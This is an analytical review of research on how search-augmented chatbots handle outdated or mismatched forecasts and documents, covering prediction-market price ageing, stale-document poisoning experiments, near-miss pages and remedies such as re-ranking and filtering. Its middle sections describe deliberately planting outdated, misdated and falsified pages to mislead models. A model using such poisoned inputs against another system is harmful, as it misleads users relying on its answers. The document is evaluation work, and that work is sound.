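But on average, the constant-rate model does almost as well as market prices. Fan and colleagues collected sets of Polymarket contracts on the same question about a geopolitical conflict, with different deadlines. For each day, they took the price for the last deadline, spread that probability over the remaining time at a constant daily rate, and compared the result with the prices for the earlier deadlines. Using the actual prices reduced the error in predicting the date by 9% on a logarithmic score, with an uncertainty range from −7% to 26%. Nearly all of the improvement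 came on days when the event looked at least 50% likely. When it looked less than 20% likely, the constant rate did better than the prices.

The formula is therefore a reasonable way to adjust for the time since the forecast was made, if the event is unscheduled and still looks unlikely. This evidence covers only conflicts, and a chatbot would still have to check for news.

### When the event has already happened

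The worst mistake is to quote a probability for something that has already happened. Under the constant-rate model, an event with a 30% chance over the year has a 23.5% chance of happening in the first nine months. If it has happened, quoting the old 30% gives a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49. If it hasn't, the forecast should be 8.5%, and the squared difference between that and 30% is only about 0.05. Weighted by their chances, these errors come to 0.115 and 0.035, so about three-quarters of the expected error comes from cases where the event has already happened. Searching for whether the event has happened is therefore more useful than working out a precise correction for the time that has passed.

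A live prediction-market price usually reflects an event's outcome quickly. For 208 conflict-related events, Fan and colleagues used a language model with web search to find the first public report that satisfied the contract's rules, then compared its time with when the price reached 95 cents and stayed high. The median difference was two minutes. But an article that quoted the price the day before will still show the old number years later.

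### How fast market prices improve

One way to measure how much accuracy a forecast loses as it ages is to score a market's earlier and later prices on the same questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, July 2026) includes data of this kind, although its aim was to compare language models with people. Douven took 208 questions from the play-money site Manifold that had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026 and had at least 75 traders each. To compare each of 15 models fairly with the market, Douven looked up each question's price on the date the model's training data ended.

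Prices from March 2023 had a Brier score of 0.230, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score fell to 0.204 for prices from September 2024, 0.142 for January 2025, 0.132 for August 2025 and 0.098 for the final prices. The September 2024 prices therefore had about twice the error of the final ones.

These scores don't show how much accuracy a forecast loses per month, because the questions resolved at different times. In September 2024, some prices were more than a year from the result and others less than two months. About a quarter of the questions had no trades before the earliest dates, so Douven used the creator's opening price, which was sometimes set after those dates. About 156 of the 208 questions had already resolved by August 2025, so their "August" prices were final prices. If those 156 scored 0.098, as the full set did at final prices, the other 52 must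 have scored about 0.23. This rough estimate suggests that prices a few months before the result were much less accurate than the August average implies.

Other studies followed the same events over shorter periods. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared Kalshi's prices a day before NBA basketball games with the last prices before the games began. *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project from the Laidlaw Scholars Network, covered NBA games, film awards, US elections and economic releases.

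| Events | Age of the earlier price | Brier score, earlier price | Brier score, late price |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA games, Kalshi | 1 day | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| NBA games, Polymarket | 5 days | 0.216 | 0.199 |
| Economic releases, Polymarket | 7 days | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Film awards, Polymarket | 39 days | 0.164 | 0.130 |

The late NBA prices have much worse scores than week-old prices on economic releases because basketball games are hard to predict, not because the prices are out of date. The effect of age is the difference between the two scores in each row. For the Kalshi games it was 0.0046, which corresponds to a typical revision of about seven percentage points if the late prices were well calibrated.

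Forecasts of film awards improved the most, but all of the improvement came at least a week before the ceremony. The student project attributes it to the results of earlier awards, which help predict the Oscars. A price from before those results is therefore much less accurate than one from after them, but in the final week a price that is a few days old is almost as accurate as a current one.

Comparisons of forecasts at different ages should use the same events, because averages over different sets of markets can be misleading. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) quotes Brier scores for Polymarket's larger markets of 0.0159 a day before resolution and 0.0256 twelve hours before. The later score is worse, more likely because the two averages cover different markets, some of which were harder to predict, than because prices became less accurate as the result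 approached.

Even for the same event, a newer price is more accurate only on average. At the end of January 2026, the contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February traded at about 60 cents. By the day before the strike, it had fallen to 7 cents, so a user would have gotten a better forecast from a month-old article than from the live market.

### Why no single age limit works

No single age limit on the forecasts a chatbot quotes would suit every question. Fan and colleagues compared their conflict-related events with 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, looking at contracts on outcomes that did occur. A week ahead, the price was at least 50 cents for 98% of the rate decisions but only 43% of the conflict-related events. A day ahead, the shares were 100% and 56%. These figures leave out events that traders expected but that never happened, so they don't measure overall accuracy.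 They do show that a 24-hour limit would reject week-old prices that were usually good enough to identify the coming rate decision, and accept day-old prices that often gave little warning of a military strike.

A forecast's age is a poor guide to how wrong it has become, even for a single question. For instance, the Metaculus median date for general AI moved by years and then returned almost to where it had been.

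In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 factual questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers were likely to change, from within an hour to answers that should never change. The expected rate of change was steady for 2,910 of the questions and depended on the circumstances for the other 1,121. For example, the answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change within hours during the Games, and then stays the same for years. A separate age limit for each question would therefore not be enough either, because the limits for some questions would have to change with events.

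These classes reflect expected rather than recorded changes. A language model classified each question thirteen times, and the question received the most common class. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority view matched the assigned class 76% of the time.

Forecasts can also go out of date much faster than the facts they are about. The European Central Bank's interest rate stays the same between decisions, but the chance of a cut at the next meeting can change with every inflation report. A chatbot could correctly assume that the current rate will hold for another month and still be wrong to rely on last week's odds of a cut.

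Piryani and colleagues also tested whether six open-weight models, all much weaker than today's best, could classify questions by how soon their answers would change. The best of the six, Gemma 3, put 52% of questions in the right class, and 79% in either the right class or a neighbouring one. They then gave Gemma 3 questions whose answers change faster or slower depending on circumstances, each with two different descriptions of the situation. It chose the right class for a single description a little under half the time, but got both right for only 15% of the questions.

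## Do models notice that a source has expired?

When a search returns an outdated document, a language model often follows it, even if the model would have answered correctly without the document. The experiments that show this used facts and rules, not forecasts, so applying their results to a quoted probability requires a separate argument.

The most detailed tests come from Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A typical change is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which ended four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies. For each question, they prepared one current and one outdated piece of evidence from dated official sources. Each piece was just a header with a year and a statement of the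 recommended approach.

### One outdated document is often enough

Ahmed and colleagues first asked each model the questions without a document and kept only those it answered correctly. They then added the outdated document and counted the answers that were no longer correct. Without the first step, the count would have included errors that retrieval didn't cause, because a model that had never learned of a change would give the old answer with or without the document.

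These percentages therefore cover only questions that the model had initially answered correctly, and each model has its own set of these questions. The percentages are not error rates for all questions.

In medicine, the outdated document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers (16 of 53) and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's (19 of 51). Both are small open-weight models, and the prompt did not tell them to trust the document. When the prompt added "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A developer who wants a chatbot to rely on its sources rather than its memory might well write a similar instruction.

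Calling a document "most current" can also mislead a model. When models had no instruction to follow the document, this label raised Qwen's error rate from 37% to 61% but had no clear effect on Llama's. An old article headed "latest odds" could mislead a model in the same way.

With the instruction to follow the document, the share of overturned answers ranged from 17% to 91% across the small models and larger versions of both. Llama 3.1 70B had both the lowest share, in software, and the highest, in medicine. Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Across the subjects other than medicine, about 15–17% of the small Llama model's answers and 29–44% of the small Qwen model's were overturned even without the instruction.

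In medicine, when models received the current document after answering incorrectly, they corrected 97–100% of their errors. They were also told to follow the document in that test, so the result should be compared with the 66% and 75% measured with that instruction, not the 30% and 37% measured without it. The models followed nearly every current document and most outdated ones, which suggests they were mainly obeying the instruction.

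GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly without a document. When given an outdated document, it no longer answered correctly on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right, along with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which instruction GPT-5.5 received. They probably told it to follow the document, because they discuss the result alongside others obtained with that instruction and say they used the same wording across their behavioral tests. If so, the result shows that a strong model will give up correct answers when told to follow an outdated document, but not how often it would do so without that instruction.

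Older models were already known to sometimes rely on outdated sources even when they could see the dates. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. They gave the models the current date and each passage's date, and told them to prefer the newest information. When given the current passage and two merely related ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and gave false information on 4%. Adding one outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers to 81% and raised the share with false information to 15%.

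### A document's date and its period of validity

A document's date records when it was written or published. Its period of validity is the time during which its content applies. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force, and one from last month may already have been withdrawn.

An expired document can also be the right source when a question is about the period it covered. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Bangladeshi customs rules from 1969 to 2025, where each new rule replaces an earlier one from a stated date. Given the right documents, the best model found the duty rate in force on a given date 75% of the time. In another test, a misleading opening passage stated the wrong version of a rule, and no model scored above 28%, even with the correct documents in the same prompt. The scoring was strict, requiring the right dates as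 well as the right meaning.

To separate the two kinds of date, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 changes for which official sources clearly establish when the old recommendation stopped applying. They showed a model the same old evidence twice, changing only the evaluation date, which fell before the change in one prompt and after it in the other. Each time, they asked the model to choose between the old and the new answer. One version of the prompts gave only the dates. Two others also stated when the evidence stopped applying, one in prose and the other in a small table.

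The table below gives the share of old answers while the evidence was valid minus the share after it expired, in percentage points. A model that always switched at the right time would score 100, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in prose | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
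| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only the dates, one of the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one on 6 of the 50 questions, and the other on 7. When the prompt stated the expiry date, Qwen switched on all 50 with both prose and the table, and Llama switched on 47 with prose and all 50 with the table.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply an explicit validity rule but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. But ordinary dates don't contain the rule. If a recommendation is from 2019 and the question is from 2025, the prompt doesn't show whether somebody withdrew the recommendation in 2023, so the model must have learned that in training. The large models probably had in many cases, since without a document Qwen answered 62% of all 317 questions correctly and Llama 73%. Missing knowledge is therefore part of the explanation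 but probably not all of it.

Where the date appears in the prompt can also matter. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. With reasoning switched off, nine of twelve models gave only the outdated answer 41–99% of the time when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contained a date after the reform. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so only 1% of the time. Starting the question with "as of" and a date worked much better than putting today's date in the system prompt, and it cut GPT-6's share of outdated answers by 74 percentage points.

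### What happens inside the model

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, at each position in the text. Ahmed and colleagues copied the state at the evaluation date from a prompt in which the evidence was still valid into the matching prompt in which it had expired. In Llama 3.1 70B, this moved the model's preference between the two answers by 7.82 units on its internal scale, about as much as changing the date in the prompt had (7.78). Copying the state at the document's own date moved it by only 0.03.

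This is less surprising than it may sound, because the two prompts differ only in the evaluation date and copying at the model's first layer was close to retyping that date. Ahmed and colleagues learned more by following the effect through the later layers, where they identified components that carried it to the answer. The same components also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number passes a threshold, so the models seem to use a general comparison mechanism rather than one dedicated to expiry.

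The experiment covers 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already preferred the right answer at each date. It shows that when a model uses the evaluation date, that date can determine its answer. It doesn't explain why models often fail to use the date, or show whether the same components matter in free-form answers or commercial search products.

### Recognizing the problem and acting on it

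A model may recognize that a document is outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues gave the two small models one medical recommendation at a time, with its date and the evaluation date, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labeled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded. It could correctly answer 53 of the corresponding questions on its own, but when another prompt told it to follow the document, it gave the superseded recommendation for 32 of those 53.

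Llama's labels did not discriminate very well, since it also called 39 of the 87 current recommendations superseded. Qwen rarely used that label, but it called 76 of the outdated recommendations uncertain and only one of the current ones. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this does not identify the actual change. It would still be quite useful as a warning. A system could ask the question separately and search again, or add a flag, whenever the answer is anything other than "current".

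That second search has to target the document that ends the first one's validity. This document often uses different words from the first, so a search engine may not rank it highly. According to *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a system asked whether a drug approval is still valid retrieves the approval rather than the recall notice, because the approval matches the question best.

Models with live search often don't check for changes unless the user asks about them. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested eight recent models on people who had died or left office after the models' training data ended. For instance, when asked directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive, a model could look it up. The indirect version asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for an anthology, and the model failed if it suggested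 Hoare.

When models used their own companies' search tools and a high reasoning setting, their accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 percentage points lower for indirect requests than for direct ones. GPT-5.4 fell only from 100% to 92%, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.5% to 69%. Where Phukan and colleagues could inspect the searches, they found that in most of these failures the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning helped almost entirely because it led the models to check whether the person had died.

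Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model had named the person in all three attempts without search, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary requests. A question about a forecast is also more direct than a request for foreword writers. Someone who asks for the odds that a prime minister will resign names the event, and a search for those odds may well return news of the resignation. But the user hasn't asked whether the prime minister has already resigned, and a model that finds a market price first may stop searching.

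### Ranking newer documents first

A search system can also try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents per question. They compared ordinary search, which returned the closest match in meaning, with a re-ranker that reordered the top four matches. The re-ranker weighted similarity and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording that indicated one document replaced another.

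The tests covered answers in law and medicine, using Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced the share of correct answers that were overturned by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. In law, Qwen's share fell from 64% to 54%. Even with the re-ranker, more than half of the correct answers were overturned in every case.

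Without dates, the share fell by one to four points in three cases and rose by about one in the fourth, but none of these changes was significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, which was worse than ordinary search. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how this affected the models' answers, but it is very unlikely to have improved them.

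Dates on the web are often unreliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a forecasting system that needed to exclude pages published after a certain date. Several of the search services its developers tried had unreliable date filters or none. They chose one that worked quite well, but still had to check the contents of the pages it returned.

The re-ranker's task was also easy in one respect, because the newest document in the collection was always the right one. On the real web, a new article can repeat old information. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an AI search system that addresses part of this problem. A language model estimates an expiry cutoff for each time-sensitive query, and the system compares that cutoff with the date of a document's content. Unclear cases can go to a human reviewer. But as with any age limit, news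 can make a forecast outdated before the stored cutoff is reached.

### Limits of the evidence

The study by Ahmed and colleagues is careful in several ways, but its main results come from small samples of short, artificial prompts. A real search result is longer and usually comes with others, some of which may be newer. Most of the models it tested are also now old.

The scoring is fairly reliable. A language model classified each answer as current, superseded or unclear, and agreed with the final human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200. Agreement was lowest on platform policy, at 84%. The two human annotators initially agreed with each other on only 76% of the answers, and a third person settled the rest.

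A more important limit here is that Ahmed and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't clearly current as a failure. A model that gave the old recommendation but warned that it might have been withdrawn would probably have failed, even though it had told the user about the problem. The paper doesn't report how many answers contained such a warning, so its figures don't measure how often models relay outdated information without one, even for facts.

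### What carries over to forecasts

A market whose deadline has passed is the closest match to the successful condition in the date experiment. If the page lists a contract as covering events up to 31 December, and the model has today's date, 5 January, it can compare that date with a clear deadline. A large model should usually get this right, although nobody seems to have tested it with forecasts.

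Most stale forecasts contain far fewer signs that they are out of date. A market page usually states a deadline but not when its price stopped being informative. For example, the Polymarket price for a US strike on Iran by the end of March rose from 28% to 63% while the deadline was still more than a month away. A model that checked only the deadline would have found nothing wrong with the 28% price.

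Official bodies announce when they withdraw a guideline, but old market odds come with no such notice. To judge last month's odds, a model has to find out what has happened since, decide whether it would have mattered to traders, and allow for the time that has passed. This task is closer to the dates-only condition, in which the large models rarely switched, than to the condition with a stated expiry.

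Unlike an overruled legal doctrine, an old forecast may still be close to the current probability, or be the best estimate anyone has published. A recent market price is particularly valuable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that when a benchmark uses the human crowd's forecast as the standard, a system can match it by copying it. Training a chatbot to distrust every retrieved price would therefore throw away good information.

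The percentages from Ahmed and colleagues don't apply to forecasts. They measure how often a document displaced a correct answer that the model already had, and a chatbot usually has no reliable probability of its own for next month's events. Without one, it might relay an old forecast more readily, or it might be more cautious because many models have learned that odds change quickly. Only a test with forecasts could show which of these happens.

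A chatbot may have no information about how old a price is. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found that the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI often answer from stored copies of web pages without showing the user how old the copy is. Every 45 minutes for about three days, they asked these services and Google's for numbers that only increase, such as the count of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven.

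Chen and colleagues gave the services specific web addresses to read, and they didn't test prices or the data feeds that some chatbots take directly from exchanges. But an eleven-hour delay on a market page could easily span an election night. Chen and colleagues also found that none of the services read text that a page loads through JavaScript, which is code that runs in the visitor's browser. If an exchange displays its prices that way, the chatbot may have to get the number from an older article.

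A fresh copy of a page can also contain an old price. As Douven explains, Manifold displays the probability left by the last bet. A market without any bets shows the probability its creator chose, which is 50% by default. A chatbot that opened such a page today could truthfully report that Manifold "currently" gives the event a 50% chance, even though nobody had made a forecast.

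## Do models notice that a source answers a different question?

Models often don't notice, at least when the question is about facts. When researchers gave search-augmented models extra pages that were true but answered a slightly different question, the models usually became less accurate, in one case by 17 percentage points. Nobody seems to have run the same test with forecasts, but a few cases from forecasting research show models making similar errors.

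### How a near-miss source gets in

A source that answers a slightly different question can enter at any step of a search. When a user asks how likely a prime minister is to leave office in the next twelve months, the model might search for "prime minister resignation odds". This query omits the twelve-month deadline, so it gives the search engine no basis for ranking a market with the right deadline above others.

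The model then decides what to read, which may be very little. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, used its own web search, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases and answered from snippets, the short extracts shown in the search results. In one case, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal five months after someone else had taken over.

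In a second experiment, seven model configurations received the same search results. Of the answers based only on snippets, 6.4% were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This gap may be partly because the weaker models opened fewer pages. But when Walters and colleagues put the right page directly into the prompt for one model, Gemma 4 31B, the number of outdated sports claims it accepted fell from 14 out of 50 to none.

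Reading only the snippet is a particular problem with forecasts. The snippet may well contain a market's title and price, but the resolution criteria are usually further down the page.

### Failures after the search has succeeded

Models can also find and open the right page and still answer incorrectly. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 questions with fast-changing answers from three existing benchmarks. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had refined each of the hardest 64 for *SealQA* until several models repeatedly failed it.

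GPT-5.4 had the best overall accuracy, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool and 48.6% without search. With three other search tools, it scored between 36% and 43%, lower than without search. On the SealQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 56.2%. Stronger models have come out since.

Hu and colleagues examined where the two leading systems went wrong. They first checked the reference answers by hand and set aside errors that weren't the systems' fault. Most of the faulty reference answers had gone out of date. For each remaining error, they checked whether the search had returned the evidence needed for the right answer. If it hadn't, they had a language model judge whether the queries were reasonable, to distinguish bad queries from failed searches.

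They then ran the model again, using only the reference pages. If it still failed, the problem was how it interpreted the evidence. If it succeeded, they ran it once more with the reference pages and everything the original search had returned. If it failed this time, the other pages had distracted it.

Among GPT-5.4's errors, 88.9% involved a failure in these reruns, and 27.8% involved a bad query or a failed search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because the reruns supplied any missing reference pages, so one error could count as both kinds. So in at least 61% of GPT-5.4's errors and 77% of Gemini's, the search had found the evidence and the model still got the answer wrong, mainly because of distraction.

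Two PhD students reviewed 94 of these diagnoses and almost always agreed with them. But they could see each diagnosis and its supporting evidence, which makes agreement more likely than if they had diagnosed each case independently.

### Adding near-miss pages on purpose

The reruns show that other pages distracted the models, but not which kind of page was responsible. Hu and colleagues therefore built a controlled version in which each question came with its reference pages and up to 20 misleading ones. In one setting, all the misleading pages were outdated. In another, about half were instead near-miss pages, which were real web pages that answered a similar question, for example about the United States instead of the whole world. Where possible, the near-miss pages were newer than the reference pages.

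One question was who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year the most times. An outdated page listed two sound engineers as tied with four wins each. A newer near-miss page named Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins. This is true, but the question was not limited to artists.

With the reference pages alone, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered this by 6.3 points, and adding a mixture of outdated and near-miss pages lowered it by 15.3. The amount of text was similar, so the extra nine-point drop came from the type of page, although its uncertainty range is 1.4 to 16.7 points. The extra drop was smaller for the two other models, at 5.4 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and 2.1 for Qwen3.8-27B.

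The prompt told the models to ignore documents that did not address the question. But it also told them that the fact changes over time, that the documents would therefore conflict, and that they should find the latest value. This may have encouraged them to treat a newer page about something else as an update. A prompt that warned as clearly about documents answering a different question as about outdated ones might have produced a smaller loss.

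The remaining settings added deliberate misinformation. Five of the misleading pages were old pages with new dates, and five were copies of reference pages with a false answer inserted. GPT-5.4-mini's loss grew to 27.8 points, and to 36.8 when the prompt hid the pages' web addresses.

Hu and colleagues also swapped dates or source domains between the reference pages and the misleading ones, leaving the text unchanged. Swapping dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points in the outdated-only setting, and swapping domains lowered it by 23.6 points in the setting with misinformation. They rightly conclude that models rely heavily on dates and sources rather than content, but this reliance isn't always a mistake. The false pages had domains such as "totally-real-news.info", and a careful human reader would also distrust a correct page with that address.

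A near-miss page can have an accurate date, source and content, so the only way to detect the mismatch is to compare the page with the question.

### Which remedies helped?

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of processing the pages before the model answered. Re-ranking scored each page for relevance and recency, then kept the top ten. Filtering had the model select the pages that met every requirement of the question and seemed reliable. Structured comparison had it write down the evidence and the candidate answer from each page, then compare them. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly.

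| Method | Outdated pages only | Outdated and near-miss | With misinformation | With misinformation, addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| Re-ranking | 62.5 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Filtering | 62.5 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 43.1 |
| Structured comparison | 62.5 | 56.9 | 35.4 | 34.7 |

Filtering helped against misinformation, raising GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 14.5 points and Qwen's by 15.9. The suspicious addresses probably explain some of that gain, but not all of it, because filtering still helped when the prompt hid them.

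Against near-miss pages, filtering lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 2.8 points and Qwen's by 3.5. These are differences of four and five questions, too few to show that filtering does harm, but they certainly don't show a benefit. GLM was the exception and gained 4.5 points. (For GLM with misinformation, the paper reports two contradictory sets of results for filtering.)

This is discouraging because the filtering prompt correctly instructed the model to remove any page that failed a requirement in the question. The prompt also instructed it to keep only the latest of several pages that met the same need. A model that didn't notice that a newer page answered a slightly different question would therefore have kept that page and discarded the correct one.

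Re-ranking has a similar weakness, since a near-miss page can score well on both relevance and recency. In the near-miss setting, it raised GLM's accuracy by less than two points and lowered accuracy for the other two models. Structured comparison did not raise accuracy by more than 1.3 points in any setting, and it lowered GLM's accuracy by 7.3 points in the near-miss setting.

### A more direct test

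In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied only near-miss pages. They changed one detail of a benchmark question so that the answer changed, then added pages answering the changed question to the model's search results. For example, the original question asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009, and the added pages gave the number for 2001 to 2009. This resembles a forecast with the wrong deadline, because only the period differs.

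Across three models and four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. The models gave the answer to the changed question in 5% to 36% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The pages occasionally helped, because a model could use the other answer as a clue. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gained about nine points on one benchmark.

The test was harsh in that the search tool could usually return any of ten added pages, all with the same answer. In a sample of 40 changed questions, human checkers could confirm the new answer for only 34, so some of the added pages may have been false, when they were meant only to answer a different question.

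Choosing which pages to open seems to matter as much as opening them. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 runs for each of two models on one benchmark, and snippets from the added pages appeared in every run. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent, opened at least one of these pages in 74 runs and lost 17.3 points on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash opened at least one in only 2 runs and lost 3.3 points. A chatbot that opens more pages will therefore benefit only if it can tell the right market from a similar one, and the snippet may not contain enough information for that.

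Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's constraints fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The share of runs that ended with the near-miss answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. But accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the model seems to have mostly replaced the near-miss answer with other wrong answers.

### When news changes the forecast question

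The evidence on forecasting is more limited. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. With news, GPT-5 answered five more questions correctly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered three fewer, GPT-4.1 five fewer and DeepSeek-R1 six fewer. All four improved on finance, but three got worse on entertainment and technology.

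These counts are better evidence than the Brier scores Karkar and Chopra report. They give GPT-4.1 an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitics. If the model's answers had matched its probabilities, the score could have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, so there must be an error in how the probabilities were recorded or scored.

In one case, news articles led a model to misread a question. The question was "Will MATS applications open in March?", where MATS was an academic program that usually opened its applications that month. Without news, the model gave a 58% chance of yes, the correct answer. A news search using the question's text then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show. The model reasoned that trade shows open registration months in advance and lowered the chance to 35%.

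The model had written that the acronym was ambiguous and that "applications" might be the wrong word for registering at a trade show, both signs of the mistake. But the prompt required it to begin by rephrasing the question, and it had already put the trucking show into its new version. Most of its later reasoning was about that version.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler case. When asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini correctly explained that dragons are mythical. When it had a search tool, the search returned pages about the rat's predators, and the model began to list dragons that could eat the rat.

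Karkar and Chopra also describe a question on whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. According to the paper's main text, a model correctly answered no until it read headlines suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%. It then switched to yes, treating a predicted rise as an actual one.

However, the answer printed in the paper's appendix is still no, although the probability of yes rises from 12% to 42%. Some increase was reasonable, because the news included reports that tariffs had already reached 145%. The case is therefore a less convincing example than the one about MATS.

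A third case involves forecasts by market analysts. On 11 June 2025, a model without news gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 two days later. With news, it gave 54%. The index ended up below 6,050. The news showed that the index was already close to 6,000, which justified some of the increase. But the model also treated analysts' recent upgrades as evidence for a yes, including a target of 6,050 for the end of the year. It identified this as a year-end target but still used it to help predict the index two days ahead.

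Karkar and Chopra chose these cases to illustrate how such errors happen, and they don't count how many of the models' errors were of each type.

Other studies report rates for news in general, not for near-miss sources. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let nine open-weight models search old Reddit posts before forecasting 216 Polymarket questions. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight models, but it hurt where the posts contained only speculation. The overall result somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the posts strongly supported the eventual outcome.

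*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) includes forecasts for markets on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would control a certain place by a deadline. English-language news sometimes pushed these forecasts towards capture, and those shifts were wrong 64–72% of the time when judged against market prices. Khandoga and colleagues blame the way the news framed the war. Another possible reason is that a report of troops advancing on a town answers a different question from whether they will control it by the end of the month. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

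### Why the newest source can be the wrong one

Choosing the newest source works well when every wrong source is an older version of the right one. In two earlier benchmarks that Hu and colleagues examined, nearly all the misleading documents were older versions of the correct document, so a model could do well without comparing the documents with the question.

Language models may already favor new sources too much. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports that adding an artificial date to a passage, without changing the text, can reverse a model's judgment of which of two passages is more relevant. For Llama 3 8B, this reversed more than a quarter of its preferences. The models in that study are old, and newer ones may be less prone to this.

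The newest forecast is often a live market price, but the market may have a different deadline from the user's question. Suppose a user asks on 5 December whether the prime minister will leave office by the end of next year. A month earlier, a forecasting site gave that event a 30% chance. A live market gives a 4% chance of departure by 31 December this year.

If a month's news typically moves the site's forecast up or down by ten points, quoting the old 30% adds about 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Quoting the live 4% adds about 0.26² + 0.1² = 0.08, because it misses the same news and also covers the wrong period. The older number is much better here. If the live market had closed in November next year, the two events would be nearly the same, and the live price would probably be the better choice.

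A model should therefore check whether each forecast answers the user's question before it compares their dates. But it shouldn't ignore a newer forecast that answers a slightly different question, because that forecast can show that an older answer no longer holds. If the price for a departure by 31 December jumps from 4 to 60 cents, the chance of a departure by the end of next year must be at least about 60%, so the month-old 30% is clearly out of date.

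## Does a citation show that the number fits the question?

A citation shows where a number came from, but not that the number answers the user's question. Someone checking a cited forecast can ask whether the link works, whether the page is on topic, whether it contains the number, and whether it supports the number as a current answer to the user's question. A stale or mismatched forecast can pass the first three checks and fail the last.

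Take again the user who asks on 5 December how likely the prime minister is to leave office in the next twelve months. This time, the chatbot answers "The chance is about 12%" and links to a news article. The link works, and the article is about the prime minister's troubles and includes the 12% figure. But the article is from 20 October, and the 12% was a market's price for a departure by 31 December. The number is more than six weeks old and covers less than four weeks of the twelve months the user asked about.

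The first three checks require only the answer and the page. To check whether the number fits, someone also needs the user's question, today's date and some idea of what has happened since October.

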